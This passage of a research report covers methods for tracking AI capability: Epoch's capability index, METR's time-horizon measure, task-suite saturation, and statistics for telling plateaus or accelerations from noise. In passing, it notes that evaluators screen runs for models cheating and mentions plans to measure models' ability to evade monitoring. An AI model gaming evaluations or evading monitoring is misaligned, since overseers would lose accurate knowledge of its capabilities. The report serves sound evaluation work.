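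The agreement also depends on taking the logarithm. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so a gain of 15 points would mean tasks about eight times as long. The same models would show steady progress in ECI points and exponential progress in hours, and benchmark scores alone don't show which measure describes capability better.

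Human results are another outside reference. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to Ho and colleagues' data as if they were models. On mainly technical and scientific benchmarks, average people came out at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54 and experts in the relevant field at 2.54. With such reference points, researchers can report when models passed a given group without relying on the size of the scale's units. These estimates are rough because most groups had only two to four scores.

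Designers can also reduce the problem by keeping several benchmarks on which the best models score near the middle of the range, where the straight line and the logistic curve differ less. The straight line treats rises from 50% to 65%, from 65% to 80%, and from 80% to 95% as equal. The logistic curve counts the second rise for 24% more than the first, and the third for two and a half times as much as the first. Researchers who report a slowdown or acceleration should repeat the calculation with at least one other curve. Ho and colleagues repeated theirs with benchmarks left out at random, but this doesn't test the choice of curve, because every repetition used the same one.

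### Keeping old and new tests linked

The scale can even rank test-takers in the wrong order if the benchmarks share too few of them. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab included all 38 benchmarks, average people ranked above experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI, and they had no scores on the hard scientific tests. When the lab filled in the missing scores with estimates, most of the expert groups ranked above average people.

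The same kind of gap exists between old and new AI models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* used a larger collection of scores, with only 6% of the grid filled. Eight of its older question-answering benchmarks had last been run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so the estimates of how frontier models would do on them came from the researchers' assumptions. The researchers recommend running those benchmarks on current models.

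Whole indices can also share too few results for their scores to be compared directly. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* says that Anthropic's version uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect Anthropic's data to the public data, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

We can roughly estimate how many shared models are needed to link two benchmarks. Suppose each score is off by about ten percentage points, the typical error in Ho and colleagues' fit. Near the middle of a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 per ECI point, that shifts the estimate by four ECI points. A single shared model has an error on each benchmark, so the gap between the benchmarks is uncertain by about 5.7 ECI points. With four shared models, this uncertainty halves to 2.8.

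Chaining four such links raises the uncertainty back to 5.7 points, or nearly five months of progress at the recent pace. With 16 shared models per link, it would be about two and a half months. Both estimates assume that the slopes are known and the errors are independent, so real links are probably less precise.

Old benchmarks should therefore stay in the collection after the best models have saturated them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that includes old tests such as MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande but excludes models from before 2023 because their data were too sparse for reliable estimates. The missing data are hard to collect later if developers have withdrawn the models.

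The choice of models matters as much as their number. The most useful models score between about 10% and 90% on both the old and new benchmarks, which small new models can often do. For example, GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, has an ECI score of 143.6, close to the 142.7 of o1, the best model in December 2024.

Running old models on new tests also helps because a model trained before a test existed cannot have memorised it. A new model may have seen the old test during training, which would make that test look easier than it is and distort the link between the two tests. A benchmark team could therefore keep a fixed panel of models with downloadable weights, spread across the scale, and run them all on each new benchmark in the same setup. Companies cannot withdraw those models once the team has a copy, so the panel could still be used on tests written years later.

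## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon measures capability in hours of human work, a unit anyone can understand, whereas a point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. Task length also has no maximum, so testers can in principle keep adding longer tasks to the same scale. But long tasks are expensive to write and to time, and by early 2026 METR had few left that the best models failed.

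### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR uses a suite of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. The tasks take a person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI model. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed in two hours and eight hours, the length is √(2 × 8), or four hours. If METR has no successful attempt to use, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help.

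METR then tries the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose suitable software for running it. Next, it runs the model six to eight times on each task in the main suite. Every run counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and check that it had enough tokens to finish. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. The chance that a model completes a task of length *t* is

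*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

This is the equation from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the item's difficulty and a separate slope, *β*, for each model instead of each item. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is 12 hours and *β* is about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. It is so much shorter than *h* because the curve is shallow. Doubling the length of a task cuts the model's odds of success by only about a third.

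METR computes a confidence interval by repeating the calculation many times on randomly resampled data. It resamples groups of similar tasks, then the tasks within each group, then the runs of each task. The interval therefore reflects both the choice of tasks in the suite and random variation between runs.

### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours in a 12-hour time horizon describe how difficult a task is for a person, not how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

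A 12-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every 12-hour task. GPT-5, which then had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR times people who are new to each task, so they need longer than someone who already knows the project. A two-hour task is therefore closer to what a new hire can do in two hours than to what an experienced employee can. The tasks are also better specified than most paid work and rarely involve other people, so METR warns against taking an eight-hour horizon to mean that a model can automate jobs.

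Testers also cannot make a long task by joining short ones. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times. A long task must be a single piece of work whose later steps depend on earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault.

### How the suite ran out of hard tasks

The first version of the suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

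The extra tasks made the results more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

The new suite also changed the measured rate of growth. Since 2023, time horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. A team that plans to extend its suite should write such a rule first.

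METR made new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had previously tested, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Its long-run chart therefore combines old estimates for pre-2023 models with new estimates for later ones.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the version 1.1 suite "nearly saturated". This is why Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon had such a wide confidence interval, 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

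The confidence interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, and the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. The suite has many tasks of up to a few hours, and Opus 4.6 passed most of them, which rules out a very short horizon. Only failures on long tasks can rule out a very long horizon, but Opus 4.6 had few such failures, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours.

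Cotra's 19 tasks show how little evidence there was. Opus 4.6 never solved five of them. If METR drew 19 tasks at random from that set, allowing repeats, those five would fill two or fewer of the places about one time in eleven. With so few failures, the curve would barely decline over the range of task lengths and would cross 50% far beyond it.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The task suite therefore stopped giving usable time horizons before models reached the length of its longest tasks.

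### How much the analysis matters

Reasonable ways of fitting the curve give similar answers when a suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of a model's horizon, but not when the horizon is near the edge of the suite. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves too shallow, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR then tested how much other choices mattered, and the table shows their effect on Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon. The figure for a shared slope is calculated from METR's adjusted results.

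| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 12.0 hours |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Use one slope for all models | About 8.4 hours |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out public tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors | 5.3 hours |

The second row is strange because giving the model a better record lowers its horizon by a quarter. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, where the curve predicts almost certain success. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which gives them a higher probability. A flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one, so a few failures on easy tasks make the model look better at long tasks.

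Sharing one slope across all models prevents some of this. The shared slope also predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than any other method METR tried, which is a good reason to prefer the lower estimate.

Leaving out the public tasks matters mostly because of RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed one of them in every run, while Opus 4.5 had failed it every time. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 is probably just very good at optimisation tasks. Even so, a handful of tasks could change the leading model's horizon by 40%.

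Errors in the task lengths are harder to correct. METR found that 80% of individual human times were within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are the most likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. This inflates the horizons of models whose horizons are close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. METR's adjustment extrapolates from the effect of adding more noise, so it is only a rough guide.

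Combining two of the changes lowers the estimate to the lower end of the published confidence interval. Older models' 50% horizons generally moved less, so adopting these changes would also make recent growth look slower. METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analytical choices.

### The November 2026 suite

METR released its next major update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used it to assess public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. It also adds more open-ended tasks, including the ones that require judgment, and models did badly on those.

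*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report from The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The same report puts the doubling time for task length at about 3.6 months.

The two figures are consistent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about seven months after Opus 4.6, and at that doubling time a 12-hour horizon would have grown to 46 hours. The doubling time is between version 1.1's estimates of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for those since 2024. This modestly supports the trend, since the task suites differ and the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain.

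Even Cotra, a forecaster close to the work, had trouble predicting this. In January, her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she guessed it would be over 100 hours. A work week is closer to her first forecast on a linear scale and about midway between the two on a logarithmic scale.

### The cost of timing long tasks

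Suppose METR wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two successful human attempts at each task. That would take 3,200 hours of expert work, or 80 weeks for one person working full time. At $50 an hour, the lowest rate METR pays, the work would cost $160,000. With 160-hour tasks, it would take 16,000 hours and cost $800,000. These figures exclude the cost of writing the tasks and of failed attempts.

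If the number of tasks and attempts stays the same, the cost rises in proportion to task length. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the move from 32-hour to 160-hour tasks would come after just over eight months. Each attempt at a 160-hour task would also take at least four working weeks, while models continued to improve.

Researchers can save this money by estimating task lengths instead, but estimates are less accurate. Based on METR's error figures, the average of two successful attempts would be within about a factor of two of the true length 80% of the time, while an estimate would be within a factor of four equally often. A task estimated at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160.

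Even large errors on single tasks partly cancel out if they are independent, so the average error across 50 estimated tasks would be only about 16%. But errors don't cancel if researchers consistently guess too high or too low. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a shared error as large as the typical spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

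Timing a sample of the tasks is a reasonable compromise. Two successful attempts at each of ten 32-hour tasks would take 640 hours and measure an error shared across tasks to within a factor of about 1.5. Timing all 50 tasks this way would reduce that factor to about 1.2 but take 3,200 hours. The sample should include the longest tasks, because a bias that grows with task length would distort the estimated growth rate too.

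### Too few tasks

Critics have long complained that the chart depends on too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects to conclusions "based on just 14 samples" and gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes. The model had solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

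METR's later data partly test this criticism. When version 1.1 replaced many of the tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely changed, from 56 to 60 minutes. But GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, so the criticism is fair for models nearer the frontier. METR agrees that there are too few long tasks and points to its wide confidence intervals, which most people who share the chart ignore.

A rough calculation puts one standard error at a factor of about 1.8 in task length, given 31 tasks near a model's horizon and a slope of 0.6. Reducing that to a factor of 1.25 would take about 230 tasks near the horizon, roughly as many as in the whole of version 1.1. Two human attempts at each task, at 32 hours per attempt, would take nearly 15,000 hours of expert time.

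Estimates of growth rates are less sensitive to the method of analysis than estimates of individual horizons. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the task lengths. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some people fail is probably harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. METR's adjustment for noise has the opposite effect, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too high or too low.

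The estimated growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people. Their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert, so growth would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated the difficulty of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AIs instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Fithian's approach also predicted held-out results better. He recommends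 rechecking how difficulty relates to human time whenever a suite adds longer tasks, since difficulty could level off among those too.

Another dispute is about what an 80% horizon means. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates two definitions. The horizon can be the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it solves 80% of all tasks of that length. The second horizon is much shorter because some tasks are far harder than others of the same length. The critique takes METR's figure to be roughly the first kind, but METR's formula has no term for a task that is unusually hard for its length, which suggests that the figure is closer to the second. Anyone who publishes an 80% horizon should state which kind it is, particularly if readers want to know how often a model will fail.

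### Too narrow a kind of work

The chart's tasks are nearly all about software, but people use it to forecast much more than software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, although it found similar exponential trends in other fields. The measure also isn't always usable. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) left benchmarks out of its main analysis if the time tasks took humans hardly predicted whether models would succeed at them.

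In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the strongest claim about the gap between METR's chart and real work. He compares the chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, METR's horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict.

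The internal data are valuable because they come from work that people wanted done. But Naam compares them with horizons estimated from ECI scores, not measured directly by METR. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete, for example because essential information is missing. Naam addresses this objection in his post. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this alone would shorten the horizon about tenfold. Faulty or impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap, though they would not by themselves explain slower growth.

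A measured time horizon can also understate what agents can do. Cotra describes AI agents that built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. Those projects had extremely precise specifications, and she thinks agents already had horizons of over 100 hours on work of that kind. A time horizon therefore depends on both the model and the type of task, and a designer who changes how precisely tasks are specified will change the result even if their length stays the same.

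### Whether very long tasks exist

Cotra also doubts that the scale will keep its meaning as tasks get longer. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before, but a team can divide a month-long software project into parts and work on them at the same time. Projects that take years of work nearly always consist of shorter tasks.

If all long projects could be split cleanly into shorter tasks, a model that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size by assigning the parts to copies of itself. Its time horizon would have no meaningful upper limit, and adding 1,000-hour tasks to the suite would reveal little. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. A colleague of hers at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar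 time a large team would need, which would count only the part of a project that extra people can't speed up.

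## Telling a plateau or an acceleration from noise

Steady progress makes a straight line on a chart of ECI scores or of the logarithm of time horizons. A plateau would flatten the line and an acceleration would steepen it. But every score has some error, so the points scatter around the line, and a few in a row can look like a change of pace even when progress is steady.

### Fitting two lines

Breakpoint detection is the usual way to look for a change in pace. It fits two joined straight lines to the scores of frontier models over time and finds the join date that best fits the data. The later slope divided by the earlier one gives the size of the change. A ratio of 1 means the pace stayed the same, 2 means it doubled, and 0 means progress stopped.

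Ho and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. A typical run had 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years, with capability growth speeding up at a chosen date. Each model got scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discarded scores too close to 0% or 100%. They then checked whether the program could detect the acceleration from the remaining scores.

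With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Noise affected the delay most. An eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up, but the size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The method also raised an alarm in 38% of the runs with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If one in five of the periods it checks contained a real doubling, and it caught all of them, it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones in 100 periods, so only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.

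Trying to detect a change in trend sooner leads to more false alarms. If a trend rises by 0.55 units a year and each score has an error of 0.1 units, a line through two scores three months apart will be at least twice as steep as the trend about one time in six. A program that searches for the best breakpoint has many chances to find such a pair.

Ho and colleagues simulated only accelerations, so their figure of two to three months can't be used to estimate how quickly the method would detect a plateau. It might not detect one at all, because it focuses on frontier models, which they define as models that set a record when released. If capability stopped growing, few new models would set records, and the chart would have hardly any points from after the halt.

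The few records set during a plateau would be misleading. If five equally capable models came out over a year, the luckiest score would on average be 0.12 units too high, so the record would seem to rise at about a fifth of the normal pace. To detect a plateau, testers should plot the best new model's score in each period, whether or not it beats the old record.

### How long a plateau takes to show

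A simple calculation, using figures original to this report, gives the likely delay. Suppose the best new model each quarter gets a score with an error of 0.1 units, and past growth was 0.55 units a year. That error is realistic. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a range about seven ECI points wide, which implies a typical error of roughly two points, or just under 0.1 units.

After a suspected change, testers fit a new line to the new scores alone. The standard error of its slope is

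*σ* / √(sum of (*t* − mean *t*)²)

where *σ* is the error in each score and *t* is the release time in years. Four quarterly scores lie 0.375, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.375 years from their average date. The squares add up to 0.3125, so the standard error is 0.1/√0.3125, or 0.18 units a year.

The table counts a slowdown as detected if the new slope is at least two standard errors below 0.55.

| Quarterly scores since the change | Standard error of the new slope | Chance of detecting a full stop | Chance of detecting a halving |
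|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 48% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 86% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 99% | 57% |
| 6 | 0.10 | Over 99% | 81% |

A complete halt in progress takes about a year to detect, and a halving of its pace takes about a year and a half. A doubling takes as long to detect as a halt because both change the slope by 0.55. Ho and colleagues' method was faster because it used many more models and allowed many more false alarms.

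These delays are somewhat optimistic, partly because the calculation treats the old slope as exactly known. Allowing for the uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' estimate of the slope lowers the chance of detecting a halving after six scores from 81% to about 68%. Testers also wouldn't know when the change began, and checking again every quarter would give them more chances of a false alarm. Ho and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for data that is checked repeatedly as it arrives.

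### What makes the wait longer

Frontier models do not come out on a quarterly schedule. If a new one came out only every six months, it would take about a year and a half to detect a complete stop in capability growth and about two years to detect a halving of the growth rate.

Companies also keep some of their best models private. If the delay before release stays constant, a chart of released models lags but has the right slope. If the delay grows from two months to five over a year, the public sees only nine months of progress that year. Growth then seems to slow by a quarter, although progress inside the companies has not slowed. If companies shorten the delay, growth seems to accelerate even when it hasn't.

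A shortage of hard items makes each score noisier. At a 95% pass rate, the error is 2.3 times larger, so testers would need nearly two years to detect a complete stop in capability growth and nearly three to detect a halving of its rate. Waiting does not help if the benchmark has a hidden ceiling, so testers have to rule that out first.

### Two plateaus that ended

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a score of 125.8 in Epoch AI's data. The next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, came out almost a year later and scored 126.6. At the average pace of recent years, the gain would have been about 13 points. Someone applying the calculation above in February 2024 would have found strong evidence of a halt.

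By the end of June, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 130. The pause was probably real in the sense that no company released a much better model for a year, but it did not predict what happened the next year. Part of the pause also came from starting the trend at GPT-4, which was unusually far ahead of its rivals. A trend that starts at an unusually high point tends to look flat for a while, and a program that searches for the best breakpoint is liable to choose such a point.

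The best-known announcement of a plateau came in November 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Pretraining is the first and oldest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The best public model at the time, o1-mini, scored 136.4. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025.

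Sutskever may still have been right about pretraining. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as its largest model when it came out in February 2025, scored 137.2, five points below o1. The large gains came from reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. One source of progress can slow down while another speeds up, so anyone who claims that scaling has stalled needs to specify which kind.

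### Did progress speed up in 2024?

When Ho and colleagues ran their method on real scores, it placed a breakpoint in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. The ratio of the two rates is 1.95, just below their threshold of 2 for flagging an acceleration.

Other measures also suggest an acceleration. METR had already noticed that the doubling time for time horizons might have fallen from seven months to four, which would make growth 1.75 times as fast. A later analysis by Epoch AI found that growth sped up by 90% in the ECI in April 2024 and by 40% in time horizons that October. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models in Epoch AI's data, between those dates, in September 2024. With so few frontier models that year, neither date is precise enough to show whether reasoning models started the acceleration.

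Comparing curves by their forecasts is a stricter test than comparing how well they fit existing data, because a flexible curve can fit noise in old scores but will then predict new models' scores badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earliest scores, checked their predictions for the next six months, then added one more score and repeated the test. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML's machine-learning tasks.

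The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines fit best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact rate could not be determined from the data. Five of the eight curves were designed to bend upwards, which suits testing for acceleration, but testing for a plateau would need curves that level off.

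WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows each model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. They are not fully independent, because the ECI includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks.

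Critics of capability indices argue that an index could show an apparent acceleration even if the pace of progress stayed the same, because newer benchmarks separate similar models more sharply. The index can correct for this only if enough models score in the middle range on both old and new tests, and few models from 2023 score high enough on the hard tests of 2025 to fall in that range.

Time horizons offer a partial check, since they don't depend on how sharply each benchmark separates models. But the time a task takes humans doesn't always track its difficulty for AI. Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI. The leading models passed through that range in 2023 and 2024, when their time horizons could grow with less improvement in ability. If the acceleration began in October 2024, much of the growth just before it was easy in this sense, and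 correcting for this would make the acceleration larger. If it began early in 2024, some of the easy growth came afterward, and the correction would make the acceleration smaller.

Separating the companies gives better evidence, because the frontier line can steepen even when no company speeds up. If one company is at 150 points and gains 10 a year, while another is at 140 and gains 20, the frontier rises by 10 points in the first year, then by 20 a year once the second company takes the lead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a similar effect in AI companies' revenue. Growth in their combined revenue rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025, largely because Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total.

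The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break was more than a change of leader. OpenAI's own models began improving faster that year, while Anthropic's did not. The endpoints in Epoch AI's data support this. OpenAI's best models gained about two points a year between GPT-4 and August 2024, then about 13 a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.2. Anthropic's gained about 12 a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus and 13 a year from there to Claude Opus 4.5. The early rates are rough, since the range for GPT-4 alone is 18 points wide.

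This counts against the critics' explanation. Models from both companies took largely the same tests, so if sharper tests had caused the bend, both lines should have bent at about the same time. The new tests may still have favoured what OpenAI's reasoning models did best. A real acceleration in mathematics and programming seems likely, but its size is much less certain than a ratio of 1.95 makes it look.

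Researchers could separate a real acceleration from the effect of newer tests by running models from 2022 to 2026 on the same items in the same setup. The set would need enough easy items for the oldest models and enough hard ones for the newest. If progress on those items sped up in 2024, newer tests could not be the reason. A cluster of items at one level of difficulty could still produce a bend in the trend, so the researchers would need several sets from different sources. Most of the items already exist, and the main obstacle is getting access to the old models.

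### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second acceleration is now in dispute. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, relied on the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval covers only the noise in the scores under one method of analysis. When METR varied the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and the low end is close to no change. METR also warned that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow and that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

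The choice of breakpoint can greatly change the estimated acceleration. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page, says that Anthropic's method splits the trend at a particular model, while Ho and colleagues' method searches for the best date. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the results after Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026. With the split at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With it one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28.

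The second ratio depends on only two months of progress. A two-point error in the score at each end would give that slope a standard error of about 17 points a year. METR had a year of data after its breakpoint, about as much as would be needed to confirm a doubling under the earlier calculation.

METR offered two explanations for why the ratio fell to 1.4 when it included all developers: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The difference could also mean that Anthropic sped up more than the others.

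It is also hard to distinguish a faster pace from a single jump, after which progress returns to its old pace. Mowshowitz acknowledges that public scores alone could fit a single jump at Mythos. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, since including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. The evidence for a lasting change therefore depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test.

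dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within two points of them, and dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same models. If so, they add less independent evidence than their number suggests. dprkay still thinks the pace has probably doubled, but only recently, and that it was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

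The cause of the acceleration matters more to a benchmark designer than its exact size, because the cause affects future progress. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's contribution to research explained about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at only about 1.2 times the old rate without that help. Better models should speed up research further, so the trend may keep getting steeper.

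nostalgebraist suggests a less dramatic cause. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, so each company has sped up once. Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this doesn't settle the question, because a company can move computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total.

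If Anthropic was catching up, its line should stay straight at the new slope, and OpenAI's should not bend again. If AI is speeding up research, both lines should keep getting steeper. By the earlier arithmetic, another doubling of the slope would be detectable after about nine months of quarterly scores, because the change in slope would be twice as large as before. Until then, designers should plan for both possibilities.

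An index may also hide changes in the pace of capability growth. dprkay suggests that capability indices may tend to produce straight lines because people write new benchmarks in response to the latest models and developers train models in response to benchmarks. If so, an index could keep rising steadily for some time while the underlying pace changed. Measures that do not depend on test questions would help detect such a change.

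### Pretraining loss as a second measure

One such measure is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. It has no answer key that could contain errors, and models do not saturate it as they do a set of questions. In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the company's loss curve going back to GPT-3.5, as part of his proposal for common limits on capability. Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's curve. Loss falls over time in both curves.

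Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because companies can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't capture anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, so it can be a misleading measure of progress. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists several examples.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
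|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Someone tracking only the loss of the three Claude models, which came out over eight months, would have seen a plateau while their AECI scores rose by ten points. GPT-4.5 shows the opposite problem. It had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. Its pretraining had clearly improved, so the plateau Sutskever described was more in the benefits of pretraining than in the loss itself.

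Kaplan also objects that companies can shift their measured loss by changing how they organise training or format the evaluation, and that a limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels.

Loss is most useful alongside a capability index. If loss is flat and the index is rising, the gains probably come from later stages of training. If loss keeps falling while the index is flat, the benchmarks may have run out of hard items, or better text prediction may no longer improve performance. If both are flat, a plateau is more likely, though a company could still be making progress that neither measure captures.

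Anthropic plans to combine measures of overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Regular sharing would help outsiders most if it included dated scores for unreleased models. Outsiders could then check whether Anthropic's pace has really doubled, without the distortion caused by changing release delays.

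## Testing near a danger threshold

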